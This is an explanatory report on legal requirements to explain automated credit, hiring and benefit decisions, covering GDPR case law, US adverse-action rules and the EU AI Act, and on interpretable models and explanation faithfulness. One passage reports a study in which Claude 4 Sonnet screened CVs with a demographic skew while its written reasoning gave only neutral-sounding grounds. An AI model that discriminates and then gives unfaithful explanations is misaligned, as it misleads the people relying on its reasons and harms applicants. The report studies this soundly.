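# Explanation requirements for automated decisions and what interpretable models can provide

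## Automated decisions, explanations and kinds of model

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or largely by itself. Lenders use these systems to grant or refuse credit, employers use them to sort job applications, and public agencies use them to allocate services and benefits. Laws in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere require some of these organisations to give people the reasons for a refusal.

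Many of the systems use machine learning, in which software derives a formula from thousands of past cases instead of following rules written by hand. The formula may predict well but be too complex for anyone, including its builders, to follow from input to output. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what a statement of reasons should contain in that case, and about whether organisations should use such formulas for these decisions at all.

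### From features to a decision

Engineers call the formula a model and each of its inputs a feature. Income and the number of late payments in the past two years are both features. During training, software adjusts the model until its outputs fit, as closely as possible, the known outcomes of past cases, such as which borrowers repaid and which defaulted. The lender then enters a new applicant's features and gets back a number, the score.

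*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes lending in its simplest form. The model f uses an applicant's features x to predict a probability of default, f(x), and the lender turns this score into a decision by refusing the loan if f(x) is above a threshold τ. If τ is 0.10, an applicant with a predicted risk of 0.09 gets the loan and one with a predicted risk of 0.11 is refused, although the two risks are nearly the same. The model produced both predictions, but people at the bank chose the threshold, and a list of the features behind the 0.11 prediction leaves that choice out.

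Hiring systems often rank people against one another. Eightfold, a Californian company, sells employers a "match score" from zero to five. According to Gizmodo's *Job Seekers Want to Know What the Hell Is Going On*, the score predicts how well a candidate fits a job, based on the job posting, the employer's desired skills, the application and sometimes LinkedIn. Two job seekers sued the company in January 2026. Their complaint, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that Eightfold also collects social media profiles, location data and records of device activity, and that employers typically review only the highly ranked candidates, so lower-ranked candidates are often eliminated before anyone looks at their applications. If the allegations are true, some applicants cannot identify the features behind their score or check them. A ranking also makes the outcome depend on who else applied, so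 a score of 3.5 can lead to an interview for one vacancy but not for another.

### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines a black-box model as a formula that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand. A model can have one of these problems without the other, and they need different remedies, since publishing a complicated formula doesn't make it easier to understand. COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, influences bail, parole and sentencing across the United States. Its formula is secret and can take more than 130 variables, yet Rudin and colleagues report that a decision tree with only a couple of variables seems to predict just as well.

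An interpretable model is designed so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. The training software still looks for a formula that fits past cases, but the designers constrain it by penalizing complexity or ruling out complicated forms. The right constraint depends on the field. Using few features makes a credit model easier to read, but people couldn't make sense of a model that classified photographs from a handful of pixels.

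The usual example of an interpretable model is a decision tree, a branching series of questions. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, describes a tree for loan applications in which one can trace an applicant's path through income, employment history and credit history to the answer, and that path is the explanation. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, point out that such models need further explanation unless they are small enough to comprehend. A tree with thousands of branches is too large to follow and is, for most practical purposes, a black box.

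A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. The method might score each feature's contribution to the output, as the widely used SHAP does, or look for a change in the input that would have reversed the decision, called a counterfactual explanation. Such methods are attractive because they work on models that nobody can read. Douglas objects that they only approximate what the model did, and Fresz and colleagues warn that SHAP does not guarantee correctness. The objection is too broad for counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the model can test one by running the model on the altered input. It is stronger against methods that summarize a complicated computation in a few numbers.

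Explanations also differ in how much they cover. In a loan example from Fresz and colleagues, "The loan was rejected due to a low income" explains one decision, while a statement that every applicant with an income above €100,000 gets a loan describes the whole system. A small decision tree provides both kinds of explanation. To get an overall picture of a black box, engineers sometimes train a simple model to imitate it and then interpret the simple model.

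### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not the decision is correct. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, therefore treats the accuracy of explanations separately from the accuracy of decisions.

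Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a second program that learns from sample explanations to write reasons for a model's decisions. Its training rewards text that resembles the samples but does not ensure that the text reflects the model's computation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the judge would be more wary of an explanation that looked wrong.

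Imitation models can mislead in a similar way. According to Rudin and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica worked from an approximation to COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and assumed that race was also important to COMPAS itself, beyond race's links with age and criminal history. That conclusion does not follow, because when features vary together in the data, two formulas can agree on nearly every case while using different features. Rudin and colleagues say that COMPAS's dependence on race remains unclear.

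Language models are the clearest example, because they can write fluent reasons for any decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had several models screen real CVs, changing only the cues to a candidate's race or gender. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, offered interviews to Black and female candidates at rates 10 to 11% higher than to their white and male counterparts. Karvonen and Marks read the model's reasoning for the 63 CVs on which the decision flipped with the demographic cue, and found no mention of race or gender. A few of those flips could be noise on borderline candidates, but random flips would not all go in the same direction. A recruiter reading any single explanation would have seen only neutral-sounding grounds.

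Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open problem. For example, suppose a model refuses anyone who has either a recent default or a very short credit history, and an applicant has both. The default is sufficient for refusal, because the model would still refuse the applicant if the default were the only problem. But the decision does not depend on the default, because the model would also refuse the applicant without it. Whether "because of the recent default" counts as a faithful explanation therefore depends on the test. Shanklin and colleagues show that tests of sufficiency and tests of dependence can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the purpose of the explanation must determine which test to use.

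### Who asks, and for what

The most obvious audience for an explanation is the person affected, such as a refused borrower or job applicant, who usually has no technical training and wants to know about one case. Another is the official or employee who uses the system and must decide whether to follow its output. Fresz and colleagues discuss one such user, the company director, who remains legally responsible for decisions made on a model's recommendation and may have to compensate the company if he or she was careless.

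Regulators and courts are the remaining audience, and they often need to look at more than a single case. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors may want rigorous documentation that a system complies with legal and ethical standards. A court may have to judge a pattern across many applicants. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday, which makes personnel software, must face claims that its product unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) observes that lawyers who bring such cases may be unable to audit the system, or to understand raw audit data if they get it.

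These audiences want explanations for four purposes. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell named three from the standpoint of the person affected: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would bring a better result next time. The fourth is to check the system for error or discrimination. This matters most to regulators and courts, but a single suspicious refusal can prompt such a check.

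*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse, two aims that are easily confused. Someone who contests a decision looks back at it and demands that the organisation revoke it. Someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision and looks for something to change in their own circumstances to get a better result next time. Huang and Grote add that a person who contests has to find the mistake, while the system's developers and the authority that uses it have to show that it is reliable in general.

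Researchers disagree about how much a person must know to contest an automated decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of European data protection law, argues that the person has to understand both how the model works and why it reached the particular decision. Wachter and colleagues maintain that none of their three aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) finds that the policy texts do not even specify whether an explanation should cover one decision or the whole system. How much a person needs to know depends largely on the ground of complaint. Anyone who sees a credit file can find a wrong entry, but the file does not show whether the model gives a correct entry unreasonable weight.

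### One refused applicant

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate the conflict between purposes with a refused credit application. Four features raise the applicant's predicted risk above that of an approved reference applicant. The predicted risk is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment, so higher values mean greater risk. Late payments add 3, and a run of recent credit enquiries adds 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4, but only when both are present. A scoring method related to SHAP assigns 2 to each of them.

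| Feature | Share of the added risk | Fall in log-odds if only this feature were put right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A lender that gives two reasons and ranks features by share will name late payments and enquiries. The letter is faithful about which features have the largest shares, and it helps the applicant understand the refusal. But if the figure for credit use is a clerical error, nothing in the letter would lead the applicant to check it, even though correcting it would lower the predicted risk more than correcting either of the features named. Listing four reasons would avoid this problem here, but only because the example has four features.

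A counterfactual explanation might do better for this applicant. If a fall of 4 is enough to get under the threshold, the letter could say that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had used less credit. But Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect errors in the data. In their example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. The applicant can act on this, but the explanation could be the same if the software had misread the applicant's degree. Neither letter alone would show whether the organisation treats one group worse than another, because that requires comparing many applicants.

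Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often lists of reasons fail to help people get a better result next time. They trained a logistic regression, a relatively simple model that adds up weighted features, on credit records from the scoring company FICO. For each refused person, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP scores. In 77.3% of cases, the list contained no feature that would have brought approval if the person had changed it alone. For 59% of those refused, no such feature existed, because 22.2% had no route to approval even under this simple model and another 36.8% would have had to change two or more features together. For about another 18%, such a feature existed but the list omitted it.

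There are four positions on how organisations should respond to demands for explanations of automated decisions. The most permissive would let them keep black-box models and explain each output afterwards. For decisions with serious consequences, the sharpest critics of this approach would allow only models simple enough for a person to read. A third group would build models that first predict properties people have names for, such as "narrowed joint space" in an X-ray, and then use only those properties to make the decision. Others think explanation is the wrong tool and would have organisations justify their use of a system and open it to audit.

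## Does European data protection law give a right to an explanation?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European law on automated decisions, gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. It has applied since 2018 to organisations that process personal data. Only its preamble mentions an explanation of a decision, and from 2016 lawyers disagreed about whether a refused applicant could demand one. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that people can. The Court did not settle how to check whether an explanation is true.

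### The wording of the regulation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must offer safeguards. Under Article 22(3), these include "at least" the rights to have a human intervene, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision, but the article does not list a right to an explanation.

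Articles 13, 14 and 15 require an organisation that makes the kind of decisions described in Article 22 to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks what the organisation holds. Article 12 requires the information to be concise and intelligible.

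Under Recital 71, the safeguards should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of the preamble. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create an obligation by itself.

### The dispute of 2016 and 2017

In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman told machine-learning researchers in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision Making and a "Right to Explanation"* that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They cited the duty to provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

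The following year, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that there is no such right in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished two kinds of explanation. A bank can tell all applicants in advance how its system works, for instance that it scores income and late payments and refuses anyone above a certain risk, or it can tell one applicant afterwards why the system refused her. Before there is a decision, the bank can only describe the system. In their view, the GDPR guarantees only this description, which they called a "right to be informed".

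They argued that the binding list in Article 22(3) leaves out explanation and that a recital cannot add it. The omission looked deliberate to them, because the European Parliament had proposed a binding right to a human assessment and to an explanation of the decision that followed it, and the final article includes no right to such an explanation. Articles 13 and 14 concern the stage at which an organisation obtains data, usually before any decision. Article 15 repeats the wording of those articles, including the forward-looking "envisaged consequences", so they argued that it should be read the same way.

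Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps the person do something, above all use the rights in Article 22(3). They also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Most models are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so anyone with a complete description of the system and the applicant's data can work out why it refused that applicant. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé (2017) defended what they called a right to legibility, under which people must be able to understand the data and the algorithm, not merely receive them. Other lawyers thought explanation was a poor remedy, whatever the regulation meant.

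The drafting history is the sceptics' best argument, because the legislators had a proposal for a binding right to an explanation and left it out of Article 22. It doesn't show that they ruled out such a right, since the words "at least" make the list in Article 22(3) a minimum and the duty to provide meaningful information remains in three other articles. The history also weakens arguments that rely on Recital 71 alone. In the Parliament's draft, "such assessment" meant a human review. The final recital mentions no earlier assessment that the phrase could refer to, so a strict reader could take the explanation to cover only the decision that a human reaches on review.

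The argument from timing works for Article 13, which requires the information when data is collected, but not for Article 15. A person can make an Article 15 request after a refusal, when the same phrase can also cover the decision itself.

Selbst and Powles's point about deterministic models is correct but doesn't help the applicant much. A full description of a model built from thousands of decision trees would let an engineer reproduce the refusal, but it would be useless to most applicants and not concise. Their argument from purpose is stronger, since a person can hardly contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it. Some complaints, though, don't require knowledge of the model, so the argument supports a right to some explanation without establishing how much.

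### When a credit score is itself a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the CJEU first had to settle which decisions the rules cover. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which elements went into the calculation or how it weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

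On SCHUFA's view, only the lender had made a decision, so SCHUFA did not have to explain the score to the loan applicant. The lender could not give her a useful explanation either, because it did not know how the score was produced. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and closed it by reading "decision" broadly. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The referring German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that where a score plays such a determining role, producing it is itself the decision.

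The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if no individual invokes it. A credit agency whose clients rely heavily on its scores must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions and meet the information duties itself.

The ruling also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. If the score is the decision, a bank clerk who later signs the refusal does not make the decision human. The ruling's reach depends on the facts. The constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the referring court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores. A lender that weighs the score against other evidence, and often departs from it, would be a different case.

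### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

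CK then tried to enforce the 2019 decision. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, rejected her application on the ground that the agency had already provided enough information, although it had added nothing since the judgment. On appeal, a Viennese court noted that the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her a contract because of a profile that indicated the opposite. The agency had apparently not explained the assessment that led to the refusal.

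The Viennese court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least four things: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

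The CJEU began by comparing how the regulation's language versions express "meaningful information about the logic involved". For "meaningful", some versions use words that stress usefulness or relevance, some importance, and some, including the English, intelligibility as well. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court adopted these two words as its test. It held that the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights to express a view and contest the decision, which they cannot do fully if they do not understand the reasons for it.

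Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives a person a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The Court described this as a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and its result. It rejected the conclusion of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi by finding the right in Article 15, and it used Recital 71 to interpret that article without treating the recital as binding. Its reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) had cited them in his advisory opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* for reading the provision's wording according to its function.

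The Court did not accept the expert's list in full. It held that an organisation does not meet its duty by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. Complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining, either. Both points make compliance harder for organisations that use black-box models. But the Court objected to complexity rather than to formulas as such, so a short scorecard that an applicant can add up by hand might well meet the duty.

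For profiling, the Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell in the same year that they denied the right. A counterfactual alone may not be enough, because the person must also be able to understand which of their data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The corresponding paragraph of the English judgment lacks these words, but the test of procedure and principles implies them.

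The explanation also depends on whether the "result" means the credit score or the operator's decision. A credit agency can say which changes would have raised CK's score, but it may not know the operator's threshold, and so may not know whether a higher score would have got her the phone contract. The judgment obliges the agency to explain the credit profile, but a customer who wants to know what would have changed the refusal may still have to ask the operator.

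### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet had both invoked trade secrets to refuse details. Austrian law generally excluded access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule because the competing interests must be balanced case by case. Under Recital 63, access should not harm trade secrets, but this concern should not lead to a refusal of all information.

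The Court ruled that an organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see.

This disadvantages the applicant, who may have to trust an official's check of material she never sees. The Viennese court had itself raised the concern that a person without the details may be unable to verify the explanation or contest the decision. Richard de la Tour expected few conflicts between secrecy and explanation, since organisations do not owe people the algorithm and can usually describe the method without it. That is plausible for a list of criteria but less so for weights, which he thought an explanation should include and which SCHUFA had withheld as secret.

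### How faithful the account must be

The words "actually applied" rule out an invented explanation. In CK's case, the Court required the agency to explain how it had arrived at the profile that counted against her, not just the favourable result it had shown her. But an honest explanation can still be approximate, as most feature attributions are, and the Court did not say how close the approximation must be.

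Richard de la Tour had proposed a stricter standard, under which the information would have to be complete enough for the person to verify an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The CJEU adopted much of his opinion but did not repeat these words. The Viennese court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can tell that the decision really rested on it. The CJEU answered with its general test and added that people can use the ordinary right of access to check whether their personal data are correct. That right would help the refused credit applicant if she checked her file and found the clerical error about credit use, but it would not help anyone find out whether the lender's description of its model was true.

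The Dutch data protection authority has gone furthest in turning the case law into practical demands. Its draft guidance of April 2026, summarised in Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), distinguishes a general explanation from a specific one. Organisations should always offer the general one, usually before the decision. On request, they should also tell the person which of their data the algorithm used as factors, how it weighted them, what intermediate scores or categories it produced, and how all this relates to the outcome. In effect, the authority gives people both kinds of explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had separated.

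PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the authority, in its draft, discusses SHAP and counterfactuals as ways to make complex models partly transparent, but cites a study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the affected person to check it. The authority sees no technique that can yet sufficiently explain the most opaque models. Before deploying such a model, an organisation must therefore find out whether it can meet its duties. The authority also rejects explanations that language models give of their own decisions, because a model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training.

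The authority also gives the example of a simple model whose formula is itself the explanation: it predicts the price of a house in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 for each square metre. The draft does not ban opaque models for automated decisions, but an organisation that followed it would have a strong legal reason to prefer readable ones. The draft is still only one national authority's reading of the Court. The authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, said in *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a workshop in May 2026, that it would publish the guidance later in the year.

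### What counts as "solely" automated

All these duties depend on the decision being based "solely" on automated processing. If a person makes the decision with a model's help, Article 22 does not apply, and the duty to provide meaningful information may not apply either. An organisation that wants to avoid explaining its decisions therefore has an incentive to add an employee to the process.

The Dutch authority has tried to limit this. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes a 2025 draft in which the authority argued that, for human intervention to count, the employee must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when there is reason to. The harder cases involve employees who have this authority but rarely use it. If recruiters follow a ranking 95% of the time, the percentage alone doesn't show whether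 they are deferring to the ranking or the ranking is usually right.

SCHUFA offers another way to approach such cases, based on how strongly the later decision depends on the score. Suppose that a European employer used a match score like Eightfold's, and that its recruiters never opened applications with low scores. The recruiters would choose whom to interview, but the score alone would have ruled out the low-ranked candidates, and a court could treat it as the decision. The CJEU had a finding of refusal in "almost all cases" before it, and did not say what lower proportion would be enough.

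### The Uber fine and other enforcement

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty under Article 22 so far, over decisions that left drivers without income. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, the case began with a complaint that a human rights association brought in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. The CNIL received the complaint, but the Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam. It found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those of drivers with low customer ratings. The authority treated these as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention".

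The conduct lasted from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land, and the authority says Uber has since stopped it. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The fine is about 46% of the legal maximum, which is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

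The fine gives companies a large financial reason to take Article 22 seriously, but the case offers little guidance on explanation. Nobody had reviewed the deactivations, so the authority did not have to decide how much review would have been enough. Neither of the two findings depended on whether an explanation matched what the software computed. The fine came six years after the complaint, and the appeal may change the outcome. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced up to then.

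Smaller cases deal more directly with explanations. PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations, and that the Austrian authority had ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful two months earlier. Such cases depend on people knowing they can complain. In a Dutch survey of 1,480 residents, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention.

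### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, while courts and regulators were still working out the current rules, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would rewrite Article 22. According to PPC Land, the article would list the conditions under which an organisation may make decisions automatically, instead of stating an individual right. It would also clarify that an organisation may use a purely automated decision even if a human could have made it.

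The first change may matter less than it appears to, because the Court already treats Article 22 as a prohibition with exceptions. A list of permitted cases has much the same effect if the cases stay the same. The second change goes further. Today a person can argue that an automated refusal was not "necessary" for a contract, since an employee could have looked at the application. The amendment would weaken that argument, so more organisations could rely on the contract exception. In PPC Land's view, the analysis in the Uber case would have been different under the new text.

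These changes would not remove the right to an explanation, because the Court based it on Article 15. That article refers to the decisions described in Article 22, so organisations would still have to explain automated refusals of credit or work as long as the new text covers them. More automated decisions could mean more explanations. The value of the right would depend on how easily people can make access requests. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported by the German news site netzpolitik.org in *Digitaler Omnibus*, concludes that the package would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers are among the workers who have used access requests to defend their rights.

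The amendments are not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's present definition of personal data, make AI training easier and modernise the rules on cookies. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, judges that the Council's text would make most uses of data easier, often at the expense of data protection. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments of their own, according to *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaigning site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Council can now begin talks with the Parliament and the Commission, and Article 22 applies as it stands until these produce a final text. The EU's AI Act and consumer credit rules also contain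 duties to explain, so the GDPR is no longer the only European source of such a right.

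## What other laws require a decision-maker to say

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The duty is the same whether a clerk or a neural network made the decision, so the European dispute over what counts as "solely" automated does not arise in the US. Newer AI laws cover more kinds of decision, including hiring and public benefits, but several require less detail about an individual refusal.

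### Refusals of credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. A lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice, usually within 30 days of receiving the completed application. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that the notice must either state specific reasons or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them and will receive them within 30 days of asking. An informal refusal can also require a notice. For example, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency in charge of Regulation B, a lender has denied an application if it tells someone it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy.

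The lender's reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. The CFPB sets no fixed number in its official commentary, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant would not see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

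The commentary also describes how to choose the reasons for a decision based on a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. It can instead use the average for all applicants, or any other method that gives substantially similar results.

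This is easy with a scorecard that gives each factor its own points. It is harder when factors interact, as short credit history and heavy use of credit did in the loan example from Shanklin and colleagues, because the lender must choose how to divide their joint effect. Regulation B does not prescribe a method, so two lenders with the same model could send the same applicant different reasons.

For that applicant, the central part of an acceptable notice might read:

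> We cannot approve your application. The principal reasons are late payments on credit accounts, the number of recent credit enquiries, the proportion of available credit in use, and the length of your credit history.

This one would fail:

> We are unable to approve your application because you did not reach the qualifying score in our credit scoring system.

Even if the second notice is true, Regulation B does not accept a low score or the lender's "internal standards or policies" as a reason, because neither tells the applicant anything she could check or change. The first notice would also fail if the model had refused her for a different reason. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* reproduces the sample notices in Regulation B, some of which list common reasons for the lender to tick. If the model used a factor that is not on the list, a lender that ticks the nearest item has not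 given the actual reason.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender relied on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of enquiries is one of them. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) revised the sample notices to include the score.

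The key factors explain the score but not the refusal. A lender can turn down someone with a good score because her income is too low, so the CFPB's commentary treats the two duties as separate, and a list of key factors does not satisfy ECOA. An American applicant gets both parts of the explanation in one letter, unlike CK in the Austrian case.

### The circulars on complex algorithms

The CFPB's circular on complex algorithms, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and so may not use an algorithm that prevents them from identifying those reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. A lender that relies on them must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

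A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to treat the sample notices as a complete list of reasons. For example, if an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession, a letter giving insufficient income as the reason would probably break the law.

In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. They included the 2022 circular, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), an entry in the library of the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group. The bureau withdrew the documents because it had adopted a policy of not issuing guidance. Its withdrawal notice did not question the reasoning of any of them, as NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) points out.

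The CFPB (2025) described its guidance as non-binding. Lenders' duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it is the same whether or not the 2023 circular still stands. However, the explicit warning about post-hoc methods is gone, so lenders have less official help in working out how to meet the accuracy standard. A court deciding whether an approximate list of reasons is good enough would have to start from the word "specific" and from the commentary's requirement that the factors be those "actually" considered or scored.

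### The EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists most of the uses relevant here, including recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and access to public benefits.

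Article 13 covers what the provider must tell the deployer. As *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out, the system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must cover technical features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable". A provider could argue that this wording does not oblige it to build such features. Refused applicants have no right to these instructions.

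Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them (current wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. To do any of this, a recruiter needs some explanation of a match score, but Article 14 doesn't specify whether the explanation must come from a readable model or a post-hoc method.

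Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives rights to the person affected. A person harmed by a deployer's decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the deployer based on the system's output. It therefore applies even when a human made the final choice, which is the main advance on the GDPR.

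How much the person learns depends on what counts as a "main element" of the decision. Suppose a recruiter opens only applications with a match score above 3, and a candidate with 2.5 asks why she was rejected. The employer can explain the system's role by describing the cut-off. If the cut-off is also the main element of the decision, the candidate never learns why she scored 2.5. If the main elements include whatever produced a decisive score, the employer needs that information from the provider. The second reading fits the word "meaningful" better, but it makes the deployer's duty depend on how much the provider discloses under Article 13.

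### Whether Article 86 already applies

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amended Article 113 does this by deferring Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment does not mention, so on paper Article 86 has applied since the general starting date of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that this date did not change.

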